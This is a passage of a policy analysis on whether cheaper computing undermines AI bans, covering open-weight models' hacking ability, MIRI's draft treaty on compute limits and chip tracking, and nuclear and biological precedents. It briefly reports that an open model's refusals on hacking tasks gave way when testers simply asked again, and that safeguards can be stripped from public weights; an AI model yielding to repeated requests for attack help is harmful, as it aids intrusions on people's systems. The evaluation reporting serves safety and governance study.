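The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months before it. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself. But in April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos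 Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat them.

One of the simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On another test, which asks models to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

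The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the weak result. That would make sense if a model can copy its teacher's answers more easily than the teacher's ability to work through a long problem, but nobody has shown that this happened.

By October the best open model at hacking was GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind the closed models. Some tests may overstate the lag. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so a determined attacker might do better with them than its testers did. For tasks that developers haven't practised on, a lag of six to eight months still seems the best estimate for 2026.

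### What fits on one graphics card

In August 2025, anyone with a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier, according to Epoch AI. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090. Epoch AI calculated that its 32 gigabytes of memory could hold a model of about 40 billion parameters if each parameter was compressed to 4 bits. To estimate the lag, Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the scores of the best models small enough for such cards and another to the scores of the best models of any size, then measured the average distance between the lines.

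The lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's index, about 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare models' answers. Developers can tune a small model to a benchmark more easily than to the preferences of many different users, so the LM Arena figure may be the most realistic. The calculation also set aside memory for only about 8,000 tokens (pieces of text) per conversation. Models that reason at length can write more than twice that for a single answer, which takes more memory and leaves less for the model itself.

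These figures are more than a year old, and the best open-weight models have since become enormous. Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, nearly fifty times the memory of an RTX 5090, and Mozilla's configuration for running it requires at least 64 AI chips. In Mozilla's September 2026 report, the best open model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best on a single GPU scored 23 points below. Tom's Hardware considers this a larger gap than the reported four months. A three-month lag for open-weight models therefore applies to what a well-equipped company can run. Models that someone can run at home are much further behind, though no recent study gives that lag in months.

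### The followers are not small

The diffusion model with constant budgets predicts longer lags than these. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, more speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. On these estimates, V4 Pro matched GPT-5 on CAISI's tests eight and a half months later with about a seventh of the compute. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a reduction that large would have taken 21 months. The faster pace implies a gain of about fifteenfold a year, close to the median of 16 in Scher's estimates of how fast latecomers catch up.

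Some of that speed may come from distillation. Comparing a single pair of models can also mislead. Kimi K2.5, released less than seven months after Grok 4, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index with about 1/86 of the compute, but that difference reflects Grok 4's inefficiency as much as general progress. Still, the past two years provide little evidence that a leader's larger budget will keep rivals years behind.

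However, the successful followers also have large budgets. A run of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes almost 7 million hours of H100 time at 40% of peak speed, which would cost about $20 million at $3 an hour, before salaries and failed experiments. The run is also nearly ten times larger than the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues. Rapid catch-up by companies like DeepSeek is evidence that a leader can't keep an ability to itself for long, but it is much weaker evidence that a small group can build the same thing unnoticed.

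*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, published in March 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, got most of this right. It predicted that rising costs might leave only a few companies able to train the most advanced models, while any given ability spread quickly. It forecast that the cost of a fixed ability would fall a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year, and that the largest training runs could use 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much as GPT-4 in July 2025, which is roughly on course.

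CNAS was less accurate about countries cut off from the best chips. It expected developers limited to older hardware to be two to three years behind, as long as new algorithms remained widely available. Chinese developers, who have worked under American export controls since 2022, were about eight months behind by CAISI's measure and closer by other measures. This comparison is a little unfair, because CNAS was partly looking ahead to 2027 and to controls that worked perfectly. It did foresee that when algorithms keep improving, denying chips delays the spread of an ability only for a limited time.

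### Training, downloading and renting

A person with little money can train a powerful model, download one, or pay to use one that somebody else runs. Cheaper chips matter most for training. If matching DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $20 million today and the cost falls by a factor of 4.11 a year, it will cost $1 million in about two years and $10,000 in a little over five. Even then, the person would need the right data and considerable engineering skill. The futility claim is about training, which is the slowest of the three routes for the most capable models.

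Anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro today for free. By publishing the weights, DeepSeek immediately spread abilities that would take five years to spread through falling costs alone. Once the weights are public, cheaper hardware affects only who can run the model, how fast, and in how many copies. Memory matters more than raw speed for running the model, and memory has been improving slowly and became scarce in 2026.

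The user doesn't have to own the machine, though, because a few hours on rented chips may be enough for one job. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards first. AISI's testers hardly needed to do this with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI reports that the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but that asking again a few times got past the refusal. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the safeguards also did not stop the model from attempting attacks.

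People need only an ordinary computer to use a model as a service. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Listed prices imply a cost of about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. Cheaper chips lower these prices and let people run more attempts. But the company that runs the service decides who can use it, and can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. This control let Anthropic give Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations first.

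That control disappears when the model is open-weight, because a customer turned away by one host can go to another. These hosts also let people use Kimi K3 without fitting it on a home computer. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software developers to hundreds of models, were open-weight, according to a Mozilla count reported by Tom's Hardware.

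So far, small actors have gained access mainly because companies publish weights and sell cheap services, and much less because chips have become cheaper. This weakens the usual claim that bans are futile, because those companies are large, visible and few. But it also means a ban would come too late for any model already released.

### Whether access turns into harm

Someone with a capable model may still be unable to do much damage with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. A trial of that size could miss a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected one large enough to turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

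On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were of familiar kinds, but they were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

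Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). Investigators suspect AI was involved in many of these cases, but the count alone can't show how many would have happened without it.

The trial and the reports differ partly because they concern different models and different people. The trial tested AI from mid-2025, which open-weight models had overtaken by the autumn of 2026, so a repeat with current models might come out differently. The novices in the trial were learning laboratory work from scratch, while many of the attackers in the reports presumably already knew how to break into computers and used AI to do more of it.

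The kind of work involved may matter most. An AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack on its own, but in a laboratory a person still has to handle the cells and notice when something has gone wrong. Failed attempts are also easier to repeat on a computer. Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts at the simulated network, but that is good enough for a criminal who can start ten attempts at once. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real company should be harder to break into.

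Hong and colleagues' evidence is stronger than the British agency's because they had a comparison group and could estimate what the AI added. The agency was describing what it saw, and part of the rise could have other causes. Even so, its evidence is hard to dismiss when tests show the same models becoming more capable. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

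Defenders can use a leader's head start to fix software. If the most capable models find a flaw months before open models can, the software company has time to repair it, and users who install the repair are safe from that attack no matter who later becomes able to attempt it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for this kind of preparation. A lead may help much less in biology, where Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

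## Whether a ban can be designed to withstand cheaper computing

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 is the most detailed design for a ban, and it takes falling costs as its starting point. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that better algorithms and hardware make it easier to train a potentially lethal AI.

The proposal is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines for legal purposes as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and a technical staff would track chips, inspect facilities and adjust the limits. People could keep using the AI systems they already have. Each main provision addresses a different premise of the argument that cheap computing defeats bans.

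| Provision | Premise it answers |
|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Affordable compute will one day be enough to build a dangerous system |
| Inspection of runs above 10²² FLOP | Secret research will make small training runs more powerful without anyone noticing |
| Registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | A ban cannot reach small actors |
| Tracking of chip production | Chips will keep getting cheaper and spreading |
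| Restrictions on research | A given ability will need less and less compute |
| Sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Whoever ignores the ban will gain the first-mover advantage |

### Limits on training runs

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit below the compute used to train the leading models. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, so they chose an amount that seemed safe with 2025 algorithms and left some room for better ones. Owners of existing models above the limit could keep them but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

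The head of the technical staff could lower the limit immediately in an emergency. After thirty days, either the United States or China could veto the change.

Anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method in the code would therefore be evidence of illegal research. The technical staff could also test the finished models to learn how capable a model a given amount of compute can now produce, and so whether the limit needs to be lowered. Training runs below 10²² FLOP would not need approval.

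### Finding the chips

Under MIRI's proposal, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Smaller clusters could stay unregistered, and MIRI counts on them being too slow to matter.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities would register clusters this large |
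|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

These times hold if the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed. With 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

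A cluster of 100 to 1,000 chips is the hardest case. It could finish a forbidden run in twelve days to four months, and the authorities might not find it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s because of its size, heat and power supply. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and they expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. For those, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, whistleblowers and sting operations.

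Sales records won't help with smuggled chips, and the authors estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The timetable also looks optimistic. The agreement gives countries 120 days to bring every cluster above the limit into a registered facility, but in their appendix the authors don't expect countries to have registered the smallest of these clusters until the second year.

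A hidden cluster of 100 chips would break the agreement, but it would not be an immediate danger. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses only a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model people have been using since 2024. With 2025 algorithms, a secret project would probably need many thousands of chips to surpass the leading models, and a project that large is much easier to find.

### How a limit of 16 chips erodes

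Cheaper hardware and better algorithms weaken the 16-chip limit in different ways. The draft counts computing power, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 uses twice as much of the allowance. Cheaper hardware therefore lets more people afford an unregistered cluster without making the cluster more powerful. If price-performance improved at the long-run rate of 37% a year, a $500,000 cluster would cost $194,000 after three years and about $21,000 after ten.

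Better algorithms let the same cluster train a more capable model. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, 16 H100s can do next year what would take 48 today. To give the same assurance after three years, the limit would have to fall to

16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6 of an H100.

MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. After three years, the limit would therefore equal two to six home computers, and about a year and a half later it would equal just one, even a slower one. The table shows how quickly the limit would have to fall at other rates of algorithmic progress. The slowest rate, 1.3 times a year, comes from the earlier example in which secret or foreign work partly defeats a research ban.

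| Algorithmic improvement per year | Limit after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 12.3 H100s | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| 1.6 times | 10 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 3 times | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 |

MIRI's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year for latecomers would make the limit useless within a year or so.

In three years, a few home computers could do what 16 H100s can do now, which the authors consider safe. This does not imply that a home computer could train a superintelligence by then. A government could leave the limit unchanged for a while and accept a smaller margin of safety, but nobody knows how large the margin was to begin with, so nobody could tell when it had run out.

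Large secret projects would also become harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022. With a threefold improvement each year, it would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Intelligence services can probably locate a project using 10,000 H100s but might miss one using 1,000.

Limits on chips would also slow research itself, but perhaps not by much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past advances and finds that researchers could have developed half of them even under a cap of 8 H100s. Because this count treats every advance equally, it may understate the cap's effect if the most valuable advances help mainly in large training runs. But researchers under a cap would also learn to use their chips more carefully, and a chip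 limit alone seems unlikely to stop progress.

### Restricting research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they support it because steady improvement in algorithms would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, they doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

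They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another jump of that size would reduce the safe size of an unregistered cluster from 16 H100s to about two as soon as people learned of it. Steady progress would at least give governments time to see that the limit was failing.

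Their remaining concern is that someone might find a way to build AI with far less compute than today's neural networks need, perhaps by imitating the brain more closely or returning to programs based on explicit rules. They admit that the agreement would not survive if such a method succeeded, since chip limits would do little against it.

The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and new ways to make them. It would also restrict methods for spreading training over many small sites, because these would weaken any limit on cluster size. Research for a particular use, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal. The technical staff would decide which restricted work could continue under supervision and which nobody could do, fund, teach or publish.

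The most obvious objection is that governments can't inspect ideas the way they inspect data centres. The draft proposes to monitor researchers instead. American and Chinese officials would interview them, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors inside companies that used to develop AI. How practical this is depends on how many people they would have to watch. By the draft's estimate, the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be essential. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more have some basic technical knowledge. Intelligence services could plausibly keep track of 5,000 people. Following 70,000, many of them students, would be a much larger and more unpleasant task.

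The authors don't claim to have solved this. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier draft, Scher (2025) called checking the research ban "one of our big question marks". A large secret programme would probably attract attention because well-known researchers would disappear into it. But a small group testing an unusual idea on ordinary computers might never be noticed, and such a group is the most likely to find a method that needs little compute.

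It would also be hard to say what counts as forbidden research. A better way of training a model to read medical scans might work just as well for a general-purpose model, and the technical staff would have to judge such cases one at a time. In the United States, courts might not allow the ban. Scher notes that a ban on publishing research could violate the constitutional right to free speech, and that the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

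Advocates reply that a research ban can work without stopping everyone. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who carried on illegally would lose their funding and most of their colleagues, so progress would at least be slower. Slower progress would delay the need to tighten the limit on chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single H100 in two and a half years. If the ban held the improvement to 1.3 times a year, that would take more than ten years. But the 1.3 figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured how quickly AI research would advance if it were illegal.

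### Why chips need not keep getting cheaper

A small number of companies produce the hardware progress that the 2018 forum objection takes for granted, and governments know where those companies are. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. It prints the circuits with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine weighs about 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Scher guesses that about three factories in the world make the processors for nearly all AI chips.

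Under the draft, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. A factory that refused would have to stop making AI chips. Tracking new chips should be much easier than finding old ones. The coalition could also cap the number of AI chips made each year and would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement. Together with the ban on designing better AI chips, these rules could stop most of the hardware progress that the objection depends on.

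Chips already outside registered facilities would matter less over time. Scher and colleagues expect an AI chip to last only a few years, although the A100 was still in demand in 2026, six years after its release.

Gaming cards are a harder case because they can also train AI models, and the draft would let people go on buying them. The technical staff could restrict research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently if it began to threaten the agreement. A ban might therefore slow progress in gaming cards too, even if nobody inspected the ones people already own.

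A common reply is that chips are only a temporary chokepoint. Chipmaking equipment could spread to more countries, and China already makes some notable AI chips. Someone might also invent a way to make advanced chips without an enormous factory. Barnett thinks such an invention is unlikely soon, because new manufacturing methods have usually taken decades to mature. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to copy the present supply chain.

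If that is right, the chokepoint could last long enough for a ten-year ban but perhaps not a thirty-year one. Governments can also affect how long it lasts. Barnett recommends that they keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips.

### Countries that cheat or refuse to join

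Advocates and critics of a ban agree that it would not last long if only some countries obeyed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Their draft encourages other countries to join by letting members keep AI chips and buy more. Countries that refused would face export controls, followed by sanctions and visa bans if they tried to build superintelligence. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities. To leave, a country would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

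These measures would be hardest to use against the two most powerful members. The United States and China would both have to agree to any surprise inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, the draft relies on each country's intelligence services to watch the other. That might work, because the two countries already spy on each other and each would have a strong motive to expose the other's violations. But the agreement would then depend on American and Chinese spies finding secret laboratories, some of them perhaps inside military bases.

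Threatening force is risky because a government might bomb a data centre on faulty intelligence, or use the agreement as an excuse to attack a rival. The draft requires the attacker to explain itself publicly and to stop once the danger has passed. The leading members would review the attack afterwards, but their review might be unreliable if one of them had carried it out.

### What a government could not undo

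In August 2026, Peter Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, published an analysis of fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to hold AI back. He judges how easily a government could recover from each.

| Recovery | Examples |
|---|---|
| Possible | Chip owners defeat the monitoring; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to enforce the rules |
| Difficult | Untracked chips spread; chip production spreads; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI |
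| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need much less compute; someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

These are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible. A state that has refused inspections can later accept them, and officials can, at least in principle, buy up or confiscate chips, but they can't make people forget a better algorithm.

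A trained model is almost as hard to get rid of. The largest open-weight models take up around a terabyte, so they are easy to copy. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many machines. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copies remained. Barnett therefore wants restrictions in place before anyone trains such a model.

On this list, the spread of hardware is less permanent than the spread of knowledge. If Barnett is right, the spread of cheap chips, which some people fear will defeat a ban, is one of the easier problems to reverse.

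AI that can do AI research would be a more serious problem, because it could get around restrictions on human researchers. In August 2025 the draft assumed that existing models were not obviously capable of bringing superintelligence much closer. That assumption is harder to defend at the end of 2026, when AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies. Inspectors would have to check what the models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones. In 2025 Scher called this a much harder problem.

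The 16-chip rule would help a little, because it also limits memory. An unregistered cluster could have no more than 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would not fit without further compression, so most people who wanted to run it at full size would have to use a registered data centre. But smaller models would fit easily, and they keep improving. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unregistered cluster. If people had already downloaded one, a government would have to monitor very small groups of chips to contain it, and even that might not work.

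In this way, a ban could lead to enforcement in people's homes, as Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett fear. Scher and colleagues agree that this could happen if research continued. They propose monitoring several thousand researchers now to avoid having to monitor hundreds of millions of computers later. This is a reasonable answer if the research restrictions work. If they fail, governments would still have to choose between searching homes and abandoning the ban.

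### Watching only the largest developers

Some researchers would avoid the problem by regulating only the most advanced models and moving the threshold as the technology advances. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise the European Union's threshold for risky models from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the limit would have to fall as algorithms improved.

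The case for a rising threshold is that the biggest developers reach each new ability first, and they are few and easy to find. Watching them gives everyone else some warning, and nobody needs to inspect universities or homes.

But the computing needed for each ability eventually falls below the threshold. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years, and by then smaller developers could build it without supervision. Two years' warning may be enough to fix software, but it is much less reassuring for biological weapons, which Scher and colleagues suggest may be too dangerous to adapt to. And if the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, the warning doesn't help, because even the first one would be too dangerous to build.

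Watching only the largest AI developers is enough if people can prepare for each new ability before it becomes common. But if there is at least one ability for which no preparation would be enough, it makes sense to keep lowering the limit on computing power.

### Using the time to build better chips

A ban that will eventually fail could still be useful if governments used the time before then to make chips that are easier to monitor. Ideally, a chip would record how much computation it had done and let a remote inspector verify the amount. Governments would then no longer have to gather chips into central facilities or keep inspectors there.

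Ansari examined twenty proposed ways of monitoring AI hardware and rated how close each is to working. Some are available now, such as the detailed billing records that cloud companies keep and software that recognises AI training from a computer's use of power and network capacity. The software was 95% accurate in tests where nobody was trying to hide anything. The tools that an international treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counters built into chips, are the least developed.

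Ansari cites an estimate that such counters would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. That total of five and a half to eight years is about as long as Ansari expects chip production to remain concentrated enough for governments to require the counters. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They think engineers could modify existing chips in one or two years once the technology was ready, provided governments already knew where the chips were.

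Whether a ban could last that long depends mostly on the research restrictions. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one H100 long before the new chips were common. If they improved 1.3-fold a year, the limit would still be about two H100s after eight years. Restrictions that only slowed research could therefore be enough for this plan, but limits on chips alone almost certainly would not be. Work on the new chips could also begin before any ban, and Barnett wants governments to fund it now.

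### An untried system

No government has tried anything like the full draft agreement. Many of its parts come from arms control, but its authors point out that these precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work for AI. They also call their thresholds guesses and say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

A careful design can show that the rules would fit together if people followed them, but not how many people would, how many hidden clusters inspectors would miss, or how fast illegal research would advance. The 16-chip limit would last for a decade if that research advanced by a factor of 1.3 a year, but for less than three years if it advanced by a factor of 3.

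Governments could measure some of this before committing themselves. The authors suggest building up to the agreement in stages, including one in which the United States and China would test their methods for checking how chips are used. If one country hid a few clusters of 100 chips and the other tried to find them, both would learn something about detection that they couldn't learn from analysis alone. The speed of illegal research would be much harder to test in advance.

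## What history shows about banned technologies that became cheaper

No government has banned AI research, so evidence on how well a ban would hold has to come from other technologies. Governments have restricted enriched uranium, dangerous viruses and biological weapons for decades, while the tools for making them became cheaper or spread to more people. If falling costs defeat bans in general, these controls should have failed badly by now. The same history may also help assess a different worry, that an AI ban would hold for a while and then release several years of progress at once.

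### The gas centrifuge

A uranium bomb usually needs uranium that is about 90% U-235, an isotope that makes up only 0.7% of the natural metal. During the Second World War, American engineers raised that share partly by pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers in a half-mile-long building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. A gas centrifuge does the same job by spinning the gas very fast, using roughly a fiftieth of the electricity. A centrifuge plant large enough to supply a bomb or two a year can fit inside an ordinary factory building.

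Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together through a company called Urenco. Governments kept the designs secret and required licences to export critical parts. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect the same year, international inspectors keep count of nuclear material in member countries that have no nuclear weapons.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, got past these controls by copying centrifuge designs. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975, and the country was producing weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s and tested bombs in 1998. From the late 1980s, Khan and a network of businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

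Seven countries had built or tested a nuclear device by the time Khan left the Netherlands, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Nine have nuclear weapons now, including Pakistan and North Korea, which built theirs later. South Africa also built six bombs but later dismantled them. Of those three, only Pakistan used centrifuges for its first bomb. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

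Although enrichment became far cheaper and easier to hide, the number of nuclear states barely rose, partly because the work was still difficult. Libya ordered parts for thousands of centrifuges but never ran more than a few small test groups. Iran bought its first centrifuge designs in the 1980s and still had no known bomb in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked its enrichment plants.

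But many countries without nuclear weapons never seriously tried to get them. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argued in 2014 that small teams with fairly ordinary tools can develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help, so export controls can't be the main way to prevent proliferation. If Kemp is right, the small number of nuclear-armed countries is due more to alliances, treaties and a lack of interest than to controls on parts. That would make the result harder to repeat with AI, which nearly every government and large company wants.

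### Viruses from mail-order DNA

Laboratories can order DNA of any sequence from companies that make it. The price of a synthetic gene fell from several dollars per letter of genetic code around 2000 to about ten cents by 2017. In principle, people can use ordered DNA to rebuild a virus from its published sequence without a sample.

Vaccination eradicated smallpox by 1980, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep the virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) forbids anyone else to hold more than a fifth of the smallpox genome. Those rules didn't cover horsepox, a related virus that isn't known to harm people. In 2017 it emerged that David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta had rebuilt horsepox from DNA fragments bought from a commercial supplier. The work cost about $100,000 and took around six months.

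Evans's team broke no ban and wanted the virus for vaccine research. The experiment alarmed people because smallpox has a genome of similar size. A WHO committee said that the work had not required exceptional knowledge, much money or much time. This is a little misleading, because the team had spent years working with this family of viruses, and a beginner with the same fragments might well have failed.

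Since 2009, the largest suppliers of synthetic DNA have voluntarily compared orders with lists of dangerous sequences and checked who their customers are. But in 2023 a group at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the fragments. Still, there is no known attack using a virus rebuilt from synthetic DNA. Cheap synthesis has removed the need for a sample of the virus, but an attacker would still have to do the laboratory work.

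### The secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It allows research for defence and other peaceful purposes, and it has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped to found the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it from the start. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which was presented as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

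Cheaper technology had little to do with this failure. A rich state cheated on a large scale because nobody could inspect its laboratories, and because a vaccine factory looks much like a weapons factory. The state also faced little punishment, and no war, when the cheating was discovered.

Small groups did worse than the Soviet state. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and several trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s and is not known to have killed anyone with either. It then turned to sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

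### How closely AI resembles these cases

| | Centrifuges | Mail-order DNA | Soviet programme | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Designs, parts, nuclear material | Smallpox, plus voluntary checks on orders | All biological weapons, with no inspections | Under proposed bans: chips, large training runs, research |
| Who got through | Pakistan, then Khan's customers | A university team, legally | A superpower | So far, chip smugglers evading export controls |
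| Visible facilities | Few signs from outside | An ordinary laboratory | Large sites posing as civilian ones | Huge data centres for training, a few servers for use |
| What people can copy | Drawings of a machine | A published sequence | Cultures and know-how | The finished model |
| Skill | High | High | High | High for training, low for use |

The largest AI training runs are easier to detect than any of the older programmes. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a forum summary of a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But one of the plan's writers reports an estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, which would be about 100,000 of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the largest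 designers had shipped by late 2025.

Smugglers already trade chips roughly as Khan's network traded centrifuge parts. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Western governments intercepted centrifuge parts bound for Libya, but the servers in these trade records had already reached China.

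The most worrying difference between AI and earlier banned technologies seems to be how easily AI can be copied. Khan carried home drawings, and Pakistan then needed about a decade to turn them into weapons-grade uranium. Someone who steals or downloads a model's weights has a working system the same day and needs little skill to use it. The historical delays between getting a design and making it work therefore apply to groups that want to train a new model, but not to groups that copy a dangerous model that already exists.

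A ban on AI research would also give more people a reason to evade it or lobby for its repeal than earlier restrictions did, because it would stop one of the most profitable industries in the world from improving its main product. Few companies lost anything when governments outlawed biological weapons, and companies that wanted enriched uranium for power stations could still buy it.

Three famous cases can't give a success rate for bans, especially since historians know mainly about the cheats who were caught or confessed. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that cheaper technology always defeats a ban, and the centrifuge is one. Half a century after Khan copied the designs, small groups still don't have nuclear bombs. The Soviet case is equally strong evidence against the claim that countries will keep a treaty nobody can check.

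### Why a pause might end in a jump

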